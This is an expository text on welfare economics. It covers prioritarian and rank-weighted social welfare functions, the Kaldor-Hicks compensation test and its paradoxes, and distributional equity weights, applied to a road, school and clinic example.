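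Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, follow Adler in setting zero at a life that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than never having existed. The definition is clear enough, but nobody knows what combination of income, health and companionship it corresponds to. Critics can fairly object that a choice between a school and a clinic should not depend on where zero falls. With γ = 1, the formula also has no value for lives below zero, and a person just above zero can outweigh a whole population.

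Adler and Norheim also describe the Kolm-Pollak functions, which avoid the difficulty by using g(w) = −e^(−βw), where β is positive. Adding a constant to everyone's well-being multiplies every score by the same factor, so moving the zero point doesn't change the ranking. With β = 1, the clinic wins and the school is worse than doing nothing. But the ranking depends on the unit of well-being. Doubling everyone's numbers has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only for a given unit.

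### When a policy's effects are uncertain

Some philosophers doubt that prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. If we relabel g(w) as "well-being", the prioritarian sum becomes a utilitarian one. Prioritarians answer that a measure of well-being has to be plausible independently of the moral ranking, and that the relabelling rigs the measure to fit that ranking. This is a good answer, but it obliges them to supply a measure. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, complains that Parfit only stipulates numbers, without explaining what makes one benefit larger than another. Otsuka's own measure is based on the choices that a rational, self-interested person would make between risky prospects, and prioritarians who use it have trouble with risk.

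Prioritarians can apply g at either of two stages. The ex post version adds up everyone's g(w) in each possible outcome, then averages the totals, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The ex ante version applies g to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example with two people, Carlie and Dave, to show that each version has a serious fault. A risky policy tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 80 units and which gets 20. A safe policy gives each of them a little less than 50, say 45.

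1. Carlie and Dave each expect 50 units from the risky policy and 45 from the safe one. If expected well-being is the right guide to what is good for a person, the risky policy is better for both.
2. With γ = 1, the ex post version scores the risky policy at ln 80 + ln 20, or 7.38, however the coin lands. It scores the safe policy at 2 × ln 45, or 7.61. An adviser who uses it must reject a gamble that is better for everyone, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle.
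3. The ex ante version scores the risky policy at 2 × ln 50, or 7.82, so the adviser accepts the gamble. Yet the adviser knows beforehand that one person will end up with 80 and the other with 20, and ranks that outcome below 45 each. This violates dominance, the condition that a policy is better if its outcome is better whatever happens.

Changing g does not help. For any concave g, a prioritarian ranks some equal level just below 50 above 80 and 20, and the same problem arises with that level. A third version replaces each outcome with the equal level that would be just as good, then takes the expected value of those levels. When γ = 1, the level for 80 and 20 is 40. This version satisfies dominance, and it respects unanimous preferences when everyone is sure to end up at the same level as everyone else. But it gives up separability between policies, so an adviser would again have to know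 about people whom the decision cannot affect.

The ex ante version explains why a coin toss seems fairer than giving the good to A in Diamond's example. The choice between versions also matters in practice when a policy imposes risks of death, a subject Adler has studied.

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) turned the problem of risk into an objection to prioritarianism as a whole. In a later chapter, they use the example of a single child, Cathy, who has an even chance of developing a disability. If her family moves to the city, she will have 60 units of well-being without the disability and 39 with it. In the suburb, she will have 70 or 30. The suburb is better for her in expectation, at 50 units against 49.5, but the ex post version with γ = 1 still selects the city because 60 × 39 is more than 70 × 30.

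It would select the city for the same reason if the four numbers described two children, one healthy and one disabled. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the two cases are morally different. A parent who chose the suburb for Cathy could tell her, even if she became disabled, that it had been the best choice for her on the evidence. A parent of two children could not say that to the disabled child, who never had any chance of benefiting from the suburb. In their view, utilitarians treat separate people as one person, and ex post prioritarians treat one person's possible futures as separate people.

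The ex ante version gets both of these cases right but fails in another. Suppose exactly one of two children will become disabled, with an even chance for each. The suburb is the better prospect for each child, so the ex ante version selects it, even though moving there is certain to leave one child at 30 so that the other can have 70.

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) replies to Otsuka and Voorhoeve with an example about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at level 10 and the other at level 80, but nobody knows which is which. We can raise whoever is badly off to 20 or whoever is well off to 91. The second act gives each of them better prospects, yet Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that we should help the one who is badly off. Parfit points out that Tom's prospects would be the same if Ted were not involved. If we chose the second act and Tom turned out to be badly off,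 he would have the same complaint whether or not Ted was involved.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve can answer that Ted's presence creates competing claims. But it is hard to see why a rival claim from someone better off should strengthen Tom's complaint, unless inequality matters in itself. They believe it does, so the dispute is again the one between egalitarians and prioritarians. Parfit also proposed a hybrid that gives extra weight both to people with poor prospects and to people who end up badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider it the most plausible prioritarian view, though it can still require choosing the city for Cathy.

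Her case also differs considerably from policy advice. Otsuka relies on special ties, such as a parent's or an aunt's, to justify considering one child apart from everyone else. A government has no such tie to a single citizen, and its policies usually leave some people lucky and others unlucky. The objection is strongest against a policy that exposes everyone to the same risk and leaves them all in the same position afterwards.

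Adler has defended the ex post version in two ways. With Norheim, he suggests that prioritarians can accept violations of the ex ante Pareto principle in order to satisfy the Pigou-Dalton condition. He also argues that expected well-being is not the right guide to a person's own good, since people may reasonably be risk-averse about their well-being. If Cathy's good under risk follows the expected value of g(w), then the city is better for her too, and the ex post version satisfies both the Pareto principle and dominance. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, conclude, as Sen did, that Harsanyi's premises then allow a prioritarian function.

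But it isn't obvious why prudence about one's own life and priority between different lives should follow the same function g. This second defence is also unavailable on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's scale, because they construct their numbers so that a rational, self-interested person maximises the expected value of those numbers. A prioritarian who wants to use this defence needs a measure of well-being that isn't based on choices under risk.

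### Maximin, leximin and rank weights

Several other rules favour the worse off. The main ones also choose the clinic in the region, so telling them apart requires other cases.

Maximin, Rawls's rule, ranks outcomes only by the position of the worst off. Suppose two people have 10 and 20 units in one outcome, and 10 and 90 in another. Maximin ranks the two outcomes as equal. Every prioritarian function ranks the second outcome higher, since one person gains and nobody loses.

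Leximin agrees with prioritarians about that case, because it breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. But it gives absolute priority to the worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Darsh and a group of other people have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches, which makes him the worst off. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin gives the pill to Darsh, even if thousands of others go without a cure. Under a prioritarian function, enough cures would outweigh the slight worsening of his headaches, however high γ is.

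Rank-weighted functions, also called generalised Gini functions, rank people from worst off to best off and multiply each person's well-being by a weight, with smaller weights for those who are better off. For three people, the weights might be 3, 2 and 1. In the following example, a policy gives Able 4 units, takes 10 from Baker and does not affect Rick.

| | Able | Baker | Rick | Rank-weighted score |
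|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rick at 70, without the policy | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| Rick at 70, with the policy | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| Rick at 10, without the policy | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| Rick at 10, with the policy | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

With rank-based weights, the policy is an improvement if Rick has 70 units but a mistake if he has 10, because Able is then no longer last and Able's gain gets a weight of 2 instead of 3. A prioritarian function gives the same answer however much Rick has, though that answer depends on γ. The policy is a mistake with γ = 1 and an improvement with γ = 2.

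Lara Buchak defends rank weights with a variant of Harsanyi's observer who gives extra weight to the worst possibilities. Buchak (2023) presents this relative kind of priority as an option for people who prefer equal distributions but don't think inequality is bad in itself. An adviser who adopts it needs figures for everyone in the population, including people the policy doesn't affect. Two advisers who define that population differently can therefore disagree about the policy even if they use the same weights and expect the same effects.

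## The case for asking whether winners could compensate losers

Both the utilitarian sum and the prioritarian function depend on the comparisons of well-being between people that Lionel Robbins called unscientific. In 1932 he criticized Arthur Pigou and other Cambridge economists for reasoning that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That reasoning assumes that the two have roughly equal capacities for satisfaction, which Robbins said nobody had established as a fact. He held that people could adopt the assumption as an ethical postulate but could not present conclusions drawn from it as economics.

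Roy Harrod pointed out in 1938 how much advice this would rule out. Britain's Corn Laws kept bread expensive by restricting grain imports until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Economists had long advocated repeal, which helped everyone who bought bread but harmed landowners. If nobody can weigh the consumers' gain against the landowners' loss, an economist has no grounds for recommending repeal, or almost any other policy. HET Website's *The Paretian System* quotes Harrod's conclusion that the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified". Decades later, Robbins said he would defend repeal because it widened markets and enlarged people's liberty of choice, without claiming that consumers had gained more utility than landowners lost.

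In a 1939 passage that Feldman quotes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Nicholas Kaldor argued that to make the case for repealing the Corn Laws, an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffered. He considered whether the landlords should actually be compensated a political question, on which economists had no special authority. His argument doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, because landlords judge for themselves how much money would make up for their loss, and consumers judge what cheaper bread is worth to them.

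Hicks (1939) took up the idea a few months later in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He compared the older approach to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist has to weight the readings to combine them, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set of weights, including equal weights, over another. Kaldor's method seemed to make weights unnecessary.

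Economists later separated two versions of the test. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could fully compensate the losers afterwards and still be better off. It passes the version named after Hicks if the losers could not have paid the winners enough beforehand to give up the change. The two versions usually give the same result, and most people now call either one the Kaldor-Hicks test.

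### Three standards for the three projects

The compensation test is easy to confuse with two stricter standards. The table applies all three to the road, the school and the clinic, comparing each project with doing nothing.

| Standard | Road | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses, with no payments (strict Pareto) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Winners actually pay the losers | Passes if the richest pay the poorest 2 | Passes if the middle group pays the poorest 1 | Passes if the two poorer groups pay the richest 2 |
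| Winners could pay the losers | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Nothing passes the strict Pareto test as it stands, but the road becomes a Pareto improvement if each person in the richest group pays 2 thousand to someone in the poorest, because incomes are then 10, 40 and 178 thousand. The road passes the compensation test even if nobody makes that payment and the poorest end up with 8 thousand.

All three projects pass, so an adviser has to run the test again between them. Replacing the school with the road costs the poorest 1 thousand and the middle group 16 thousand, and gives the richest 20 thousand. The richest could cover both losses and keep 3 thousand, so the road beats the school. The school beats the clinic in the same way. This ranking must match the order of the unweighted money totals, because when only money is at stake and people can transfer it without loss, the winners can compensate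 the losers if and only if the total rises.

### Leaving payment to politics

The best reason for stopping at possible compensation is that it divides the labour between analysts and politicians. An analyst can work out that the road produces 18 thousand more than it costs, and people who disagree about justice can all check the sum. They will not agree about who should have the money, so that choice is left to elected politicians, who answer to the public for it. Hicks wanted an economics of policy that a liberal and a socialist could both accept. He worried that without one, economists would reject any reform whose effect on distribution they disliked, however productive it was, and might end up judging every measure by distribution alone.

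Hicks did not think that losers always deserved compensation. Some had no strong claim to what they lost, and others had taken a risk that they should have allowed for. But uncompensated losses mattered much more to him than they do in the test that carries his name. Past reforms, he wrote, had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He advised considering every reform together with some measure to compensate its losers, and approving it only after considering the effects of both. Compensation usually reduces production, so he expected this procedure to rule out many reforms that promised only a small gain.

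### Gains that even out over many decisions

In 1941 Hicks added another defence. If a society consistently adopts every change that passes the test, the people who lose from one change will probably gain from others, and in the long run nearly everyone will be better off, even if no one compensates the losers directly.

Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tested this idea with a simulation. They generated sets of up to 100 projects, each with benefits greater than its costs. They picked each project's beneficiaries at random and divided the costs among taxpayers in the proportions of US federal income tax. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people had received more than they had paid. The figure rose no further, because the top tenth of earners bore about 70% of the costs. When everyone paid the same amount, everyone came out ahead in most of the simulations.

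The results depend most on the assumption that each project's winners are drawn independently of earlier winners. Zerbe and Scott relaxed it by raising the chance that one project's winners would also win from the next, and lowering everyone else's chance by the same percentage. When they changed the chances by less than 10%, at least nine in ten people still ended up better off in 91% of the simulations. With changes of up to 30%, this was true in only 60% of the simulations, and with larger changes the outcome depended heavily on other features of the projects.

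Adding up money tends to make the same people win repeatedly. As Zerbe and Scott acknowledge, rich people can pay more for what they want, so projects that suit them pass more easily. In the region, four roads in a row would cut the incomes of the poorest from 10 thousand to 2 thousand, and each road would pass the test. The simulation also leaves out the losses that worry people most, such as losing a job or a home. Its losers only pay more in tax than they get back. Ian Little, an early critic of the test, objected that nothing guarantees today's losers a later win. Finding out whether gains evened out in practice requires looking at the historical record.

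Zerbe and Scott think the long-run defence is sufficient on its own. They recommend that governments keep approving projects whose benefits exceed their costs, but stop justifying the approvals by appealing to compensation that nobody intends to pay.

### Harberger's postulates and Posner's wealth maximisation

By the 1970s many economists wanted an agreed method more than another round of theory. In 1971 Arnold Harberger published what he described as an open letter to the profession, asking economists to accept three postulates as a common convention. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*, restate them:

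1. The price that a buyer in a competitive market would pay for one more unit of something measures its benefit to that buyer.
2. The price at which a competitive supplier would just be willing to provide one more unit measures its cost.
3. The analyst adds up costs and benefits without regard to who receives them, so a dollar counts as a dollar for rich and poor alike.

Jenkins and colleagues use the example of a cement plant on the edge of a town. The owners care about their profit. The economic appraisal adds to this profit any wages above the market rate, the taxes the plant pays and the gain to people who buy cement, and it subtracts the harm that pollution does to the neighbours. If the total is positive, the plant should go ahead.

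The postulates have considerable practical appeal. Two analysts who follow them should reach similar figures for the same plant, and a minister can compare a port with a railway even if different teams appraised them. The postulates count a dollar the same whoever receives it, as national income statistics do. Jenkins and colleagues recommend a separate breakdown of gains and losses by group, so an appraisal can still show who loses. They also make a substantial concession by allowing an appraisal to credit a project with extra benefits for meeting the basic needs of the poor.

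Harberger's third postulate gives everyone's money equal weight, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that produced the compensation test. Hicks had objected to any weights, including equal ones, and complained in particular that his predecessors ignored the difference between what money is worth to the rich and to the poor. An analyst may adopt equal weights for convenience, but anyone who concludes that the road is better for society has compared the richest group's gain with the poorest group's loss and judged that a pound matters equally to both.

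Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a judge, turned the method into a theory of justice for the courts. He argued in the 1970s that judges should choose the legal rules that maximise society's wealth, meaning the total value of everything measured by what people are willing to pay for it. For example, if a factory's smoke spoils a laundry's washing, the law should put the burden on whichever can avoid the damage more cheaply. Posner thought that such rules encourage work, investment and trade, and that the resulting wealth provides the means for most other things people value. Supporters add that a court hearing a dispute between two parties is badly placed to correct the distribution of income, and that governments can do so through taxes.

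Wealth is less attractive as a goal in itself. Suppose a surgeon has time for one operation. A patient with an income of 160 thousand would pay 3 thousand for cosmetic surgery, and a patient with an income of 10 thousand could raise only 2 thousand for an operation to save their sight. The cosmetic surgery creates more wealth in Posner's sense, but few people would call it the better use of the surgeon's time. They would say that saving the second patient's sight adds more to well-being, which is the kind of comparison Robbins wanted to exclude.

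The link between wealth maximisation and compensation is also looser than its supporters often suggest. According to Glick and Lozada, most scholars of law and economics cite Kaldor and Hicks but actually rely on the nineteenth-century idea of consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what they do pay. Zerbe and Scott describe a legal case that shows one way the two can diverge. Two people each believe they have an 80% chance of winning a right worth $100. Whoever wins is $20 better off than they expected, and the loser is $80 worse off. Measured against those expectations, the winner can never compensate the loser, so neither ruling passes the compensation test, even though the judge has to make one. Policies raise the same difficulty when they disappoint people who had counted on a pension or planning permission.

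### A test that can approve a change and its reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky discovered that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a case by the philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people, here called Adam and Eve, would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

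| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| State B | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |

Suppose the government proposes to move from state A to state B. Adam would lose a unit of wheat and Eve would gain a unit of cotton. The move passes the compensation test because Eve could give Adam one cotton in state B. She would then have one cotton, as before, and he would have one of each, which he prefers to his original two wheat.

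Now suppose that society is in state B and someone proposes going back to state A. In state A, Adam could give Eve one wheat. He would still have one wheat, as he does in B, and she would have one of each, which she prefers to two cotton, so the move back also passes the test. An adviser who relied on the test would recommend that a government in either state move to the other.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This prevents a change and its reversal from both being approved, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked. William Gorman showed in 1955 that it can also rank a second option above the first, and a third above the second, without ranking the third above the first. Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter condition in 1950. For every way society could have divided things before the change, there must be a way to divide them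 afterwards that makes everyone better off. This condition is consistent, but few real policies meet it. The road does if payments between the groups cost nothing, because it raises the combined income of one person from each group from 210 to 228 thousand. Whatever the division of the 210, the extra 18 thousand could be shared so that everyone gains.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis think reversals are a curiosity. Just and colleagues argue that when a policy leaves the economy's productive capacity unchanged, a reversal requires an inferior good, which people buy less of as they grow richer. When capacity does change, a reversal requires the new range of possible outputs to be better in some respects and worse in others. New technology and infrastructure normally add possibilities without removing any. Reversals also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers. Just and colleagues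 conclude that reversals are no reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis in practice.

Their case is fairly convincing for a bridge or a power station. It is weaker for changes in the law, as Richard Zerbe, one of the three, concedes in his paper with Scott. A new limit on pollution, for instance, can reduce what one industry can produce and increase what others can. Zerbe and Scott think legal changes can easily have such mixed effects, and governments often ask for advice on legal changes.

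### When a positive total does not mean that winners could pay

Analysts usually estimate each person's compensating variation rather than work out whether a set of payments would leave everyone better off. This is the most that a winner could give up after the change without ending up worse off than before, or the least that a loser would need to receive to be as well off as before. Analysts then subtract the losers' total from the winners'. Jenkins and colleagues state the usual rationale, that a net gain implies that the losers could be compensated. Boadway (1974), in *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, showed that this does not follow when the policy changes relative prices.

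In an example that shows the problem, Adam and Eve now share 90 loaves of bread and 90 metres of cloth. Adam always spends two-thirds of his money on bread, and Eve spends two-thirds of hers on cloth. A policy moves them from the first state below to the second.

| | Adam has | Eve has | Price of a loaf | Price of a metre of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 80 loaves, 60 metres | 10 loaves, 30 metres | £1.50 | £1.00 |
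| Second state | 30 loaves, 10 metres | 60 loaves, 80 metres | £1.00 | £1.50 |

With the standard utility functions that lead to this pattern of spending, Eve could give up £128 in the second state and be as well off as she was in the first. Adam would need £112 to make up for his loss. The net gain is £16, so the policy seems to leave enough to compensate him.

But no redistribution could restore Adam's position and leave Eve with a gain, because both states contain the same 90 loaves and 90 metres of cloth, and the first state already shared them efficiently. The £16 appears because the calculation holds prices fixed at their second-state levels. If Eve paid Adam £112, he would spend most of it on bread, bread would become more expensive relative to cloth, and £112 would no longer be enough to compensate him. The example is symmetrical, so moving back from the second state to the first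 also shows a gain of £16. Excluding inferior goods does not remove the problem, since both people buy more of everything as they get richer.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) generalise the point in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*. Where governments can move money between people without loss, a positive sum of compensating variations is necessary for compensation to be possible, but not sufficient. Feldman explains that contradictions like Boadway's normally arise when society moves between efficient states with different prices and people substitute one good for another.

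The totals are reliable if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same, or if people have tastes that are of a special kind and similar enough. The three projects meet the first condition because they affect only income. A single local road would nearly meet the second. Economists who appraise projects generally assume that relative prices will not move much, which Feldman calls a leap of faith. The assumption is least believable for economy-wide reforms such as free trade. Repealing the Corn Laws, Kaldor's starting example, helped people by changing the price of bread.

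### If nobody pays

Even a consistent compensation test would face the objection, raised by Little in 1950 and later developed by Amartya Sen, that it is either unconvincing or redundant. If the winners do not compensate the losers, their ability to do so does not help the losers. Little doubted that many people in England would call it an improvement if the poor became poorer while the rich gained enough to more than compensate them but did not do so. If the winners do pay, nobody loses, and the ordinary Pareto standard already approves the result.

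The road example illustrates the dilemma. If the winners don't pay compensation, the poorest are still worse off, even though the winners could afford to make up their loss. If the winners do pay, an adviser can see that nobody has lost and doesn't need to ask whether compensation was possible.

Some defenders respond that the winners must actually compensate the losers. This meets the objection, but winners have little reason to give anything up once a policy is in place. Finding the losers and assessing their losses also costs money, and Zerbe and Scott believe that in most cases the administrative cost would exceed the policy's net benefit. Some projects leave more room for this cost than others. A compensation scheme for the road could lose up to 90% of what it collected and still get 2 thousand to each person in the poorest group without leaving the richest worse off. The clinic's winners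 gain only 3 thousand between them, and compensating the richest takes 2 thousand, so full compensation would be impossible if more than a third of the money collected were lost.

Kaldor's original defence, which Scitovsky also used, is more modest. The test identifies what is economically possible, and politicians decide which possibilities to take up and whether to make the winners pay. HET Website calls this perhaps the best of the defences. This defence also partly answers the charge that the test is redundant. Strict Pareto rejects the road without a payment to the losers, and an official who applied only that criterion might never think of adding one. The compensation test shows the official that a package of the road and a payment is worth designing.

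This defence gives up the claim that passing the test makes an option better for society. An AI system that relied on it could report that the road's winners would gain enough to repay its losers ten times over. But it could not recommend building the road without compensating the losers, or rank the road above the school, unless it also had a rule for weighing one group's gain against another's loss. In a 1978 passage that Zerbe and Scott quote, John Chipman and James Moore reached a similar verdict on the whole movement. They concluded that economists had set out to make recommendations without value judgments or comparisons between people, and had failed by that standard.

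Full payment doesn't settle the choice between projects either. If well-being equals the logarithm of income, the road with a payment of 2 thousand raises total well-being by 0.107, compared with 0.231 for the school and 0.194 for the clinic. The payment protects the poorest from a loss but leaves the whole surplus with the richest. If the richest paid about 3.4 thousand instead, the road would raise total well-being as much as the school, and they would still be more than 16 thousand better off than they are now.

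## Weighting money by income

Unweighted cost-benefit analysis ranks the road first because it counts a pound the same whoever receives it. A government can correct for this and still keep its money figures by multiplying each group's gains and losses by an equity weight, also called a distributional weight, before adding them up. Besides the usual estimates of costs and benefits, this requires the incomes of the people affected and the elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), which measures how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises.

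### How income determines the weight

Suppose a curve u(y) gives the well-being of a person with income y. The slope of the curve, u′(y), is the marginal utility of income, or the well-being that one more pound adds. Analysts usually assume that a 1% rise in income lowers marginal utility by about η%, whatever income the person starts from. This makes u′(y) proportional to y^(−η). To express a pound for someone on income y as an equivalent sum for someone on a reference income r, we divide one marginal utility by the other:

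equity weight = y^(−η) / r^(−η) = (r / y)^η

People on the reference income get a weight of 1, poorer people get more, and richer people get less. The curve describing how people benefit from income is Atkinson's function with η in place of γ. When η is 0, everyone's weight is 1 and the method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. When η is 1, the curve is the logarithm and a person's weight is the reference income divided by their own.

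Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for Britain's finance ministry, consider a transfer between two people, one with twice the other's income. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to the richer person, so a transfer to the poorer one can lose up to 50% on the way without reducing total welfare. If η is 1.5 it can lose about 65%, and if η is 2 it can lose 75%. The permitted loss grows quickly with the income gap. At η = 1.4, taking £1,000 from someone with an income of £160,000 raises total welfare even if only £21 reaches someone with an income of £10,000.

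### The three projects with weights

For the road, the school and the clinic, we take the middle group's 40 thousand as the reference income. At η = 1, the poorest group's weight is 40/10, or 4, and the richest group's is 40/160, or 0.25. The road's weighted total is then −2 × 4 + 20 × 0.25 = −3. The table shows the weighted totals, in thousands, for a range of values of η.

| η | Weight on poorest | Weight on richest | Road | School | Clinic |
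|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +18 | +15 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | +6 | +14 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −3 | +12 | +8.5 |
| 1.25 | 5.7 | 0.18 | −7.8 | +10.3 | +12.0 |
| 1.4 | 7.0 | 0.14 | −11.1 | +9.0 | +14.6 |

The road comes first only if η is below about 0.11, which would mean that money is worth nearly as much to the rich as to the poor. Above 0.83, the road ranks below doing nothing. The choice between the school and the clinic is much closer. The clinic overtakes the school at about η = 1.18, and most values that economists and governments propose lie between 1 and 1.6.

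The choice of reference income doesn't affect this ranking. If we used the poorest group's 10 thousand instead, every total in the η = 1 row would be a quarter as large. The choice does matter when a weighted total is compared with an unweighted sum. Suppose the school needed a grant of 10 thousand, and an official compared that with the school's weighted total. The school would pass under the original reference income, which gives a total of 12 thousand, but fail under the poorest group's, which gives 3 thousand.

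### Which welfare function the weights represent

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, sets out the weights needed for the weighted total to agree with a social welfare function. Each person's weight must be proportional to their marginal utility of income to match the utilitarian sum. For a prioritarian function, that marginal utility must also be multiplied by the slope of g at the person's level of well-being, where g is the function that gives extra weight to gains for the worse off.

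If well-being is the logarithm of income in thousands and γ is 1, as in the earlier prioritarian table, the prioritarian weights are 6.4 for the poorest group, 1 for the middle group and 0.18 for the richest. A utilitarian who thought η was about 1.3 would use almost the same weights. An exponent of 1.3 in a government manual could therefore mean that officials think money loses value rather quickly as people get richer, or that they think it loses value more slowly but also give some priority to the worse off.

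An adviser needs to know which is meant, because a prioritarian who adds extra weight to a figure that already includes that weight will count the same concern twice. Official documents do not always word this accurately. Freeman and Groom recommend an exponent of 1.25 and say that the "wellbeing" of someone with half another person's income would then get 2.4 times the weight. But they derive the exponent as an elasticity of marginal utility, and on that reading the extra weight applies to the poorer person's money, while a unit of well-being counts the same for both people.

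### When the weighted total is only an approximation

Even with the right value of η, the weighted total equals the change in well-being only for small changes in income. The weight is the slope of the curve at a person's current income, and the slope falls as their income rises. The school raises the middle group's income by 40%, from 40 to 56 thousand. The last thousand of that increase adds much less well-being than the first, but the method gives all sixteen thousand the same weight.

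At η = 1, we can check the totals against the exact change in log income, converted into thousands for someone on the reference income.

| | Weighted total | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Road | −3.0 | −4.2 |
| School | +12.0 | +9.2 |
| Clinic | +8.5 | +7.8 |

Fixed weights overstate gains and understate losses, so every project looks better than it is. The error is largest for the school, which has the largest proportional gain. If we use the exact curve, the clinic overtakes the school at about η = 1.08 instead of 1.18. For any η between those values, weighted cost-benefit analysis ranks the school first, even though the utilitarian sum it is supposed to approximate is higher for the clinic.

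Fixed weights can also bring back the reversals that Scitovsky found in the compensation test, leading an adviser to recommend whichever project the region does not have. Suppose η is 1 and the region has built the school, so incomes are 9, 56 and 160 thousand. An analyst who calculates new weights from those incomes finds a weighted gain of 2.1 thousand from replacing the school with the clinic. Now suppose the region has the clinic instead, with incomes of 12, 41 and 158 thousand. Using the same procedure, the analyst finds a weighted gain of 5.1 thousand from replacing the clinic with the school.

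Hammitt notes that for larger changes, the weight should reflect the average marginal utility over the whole range between a person's old and new incomes. This gives the middle group's benefit from the school a weight of 0.84 instead of 1. An analyst can get the same result by applying the utility curve to each person's income before and after the policy, as in the table of logarithms in the section on the utilitarian sum. Freeman and Groom similarly doubt that projects big enough to change the path of a whole economy have a valid discount rate at all, and recommend calculating the effect on welfare directly.

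Analysts also rarely know how a policy affects each person, so they apply one weight to a whole group, usually based on its median income. This can badly misjudge a policy that helps some members and harms others. Suppose an analyst merges the region's two poorer groups and takes their median income as 25 thousand. With η at 1.3, the merged group's weight is 1.84. The school appears to bring the group 15 thousand and scores 27.6, while the clinic scores 5.2. If the analyst weights the two groups separately, the school scores 9.9 and the clinic 12.8.

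No other weight for the merged group would have worked for both projects. Freeman and Groom show that the correct group weight averages individual weights in proportion to each person's share of the benefit. For the school that average is 0.66, because nearly all of the gain goes to people on 40 thousand and the poorest lose. For the clinic it is 4.4. The right weight therefore depends on how each project's benefit is divided within the group, and an analyst who knows how it is divided doesn't need a group weight.

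### Where estimates of η come from

Life satisfaction surveys offer the most direct evidence. They ask people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10, and researchers measure how quickly the ratings rise with income. According to Freeman and Groom, Richard Layard and colleagues used this method on a British household survey in 2008 and estimated η at about 1.3, with a margin of error that included 1. The method assumes that a step from 4 to 5 is the same gain in well-being as a step from 8 to 9, and that this gain is the same for everyone. Hammitt adds that it is often unclear whether people are rating their current lives or their lives as a whole.

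Other estimates come from how people deal with risk. If each extra pound adds less than the one before, a large loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, and people will pay to avoid gambles. The faster the benefit of an extra pound falls as income rises, the more insurance they should buy. In 2019 Ben Groom and the economist David Maddison estimated η from British insurance purchases at about 2.2. But people also buy insurance because a lender requires it or because they misjudge the odds, and neither reason depends on how much good an extra pound does them.

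Economists can also estimate η from how people save. Someone for whom the value of extra money falls quickly will want to spend about the same amount every year, and will put off spending only for a high return. In the simplest model, the growth rate of a person's spending equals the interest rate minus their rate of impatience, divided by η. If the interest rate is 3 points above the rate of impatience and spending grows by 2% a year, η is 1.5. Groom and Maddison's estimate from British data was about 1.6. The national figures behind it combine many households, including some that want to borrow but can't.

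Tax schedules give evidence about what a society has chosen, as opposed to what individuals choose for themselves. Suppose a government sets income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being. A person with income y who pays tax T keeps y − T, and the sacrifice u(y) − u(y − T) must be the same at every income. With the standard curve, this implies

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

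If someone pays 40% on their last pound and 30% overall, the implied η is 1.43. Groom and Maddison estimated about 1.5 from the British tax schedule, and a longer historical series gave nearly 1.6. But governments also set taxes to raise revenue, preserve incentives to work and win elections, not only to equalise sacrifice. And if a government gives priority to the worse off, its tax rates will reflect both that priority and the falling value of an extra pound as income rises, so the estimate of η will combine the two.

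Another way to estimate η is to take a benefit that we can assume is worth the same to everyone, such as a small reduction in the risk of dying, and compare what people with different incomes would pay for it. If someone earning £40,000 would pay £200 and someone earning £160,000 would pay £800, a pound must be worth a quarter as much to the second person, so η equals 1. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, richer people enjoyed their extra years more.

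The table sets the main estimates that Freeman and Groom report beside the project that each would favour in the example.

| Evidence | η | First in the weighted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, Britain | 1.32 | Clinic |
| Recent UK tax schedule | 1.52 | Clinic |
| UK tax schedules, 1949–2010 | 1.57 | Clinic |
| Saving, UK | 1.58 | Clinic |
| Insurance, UK | 2.19 | Clinic |
| Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate | 1.53 | Clinic |
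| Survey of economists, 2018 | Mean 1.35, median 1 | Clinic at the mean, school at the median |
| Freeman and Groom's survey, 2026 | Median 1, experts' median 1.4 | School at the overall median, clinic at the experts' |

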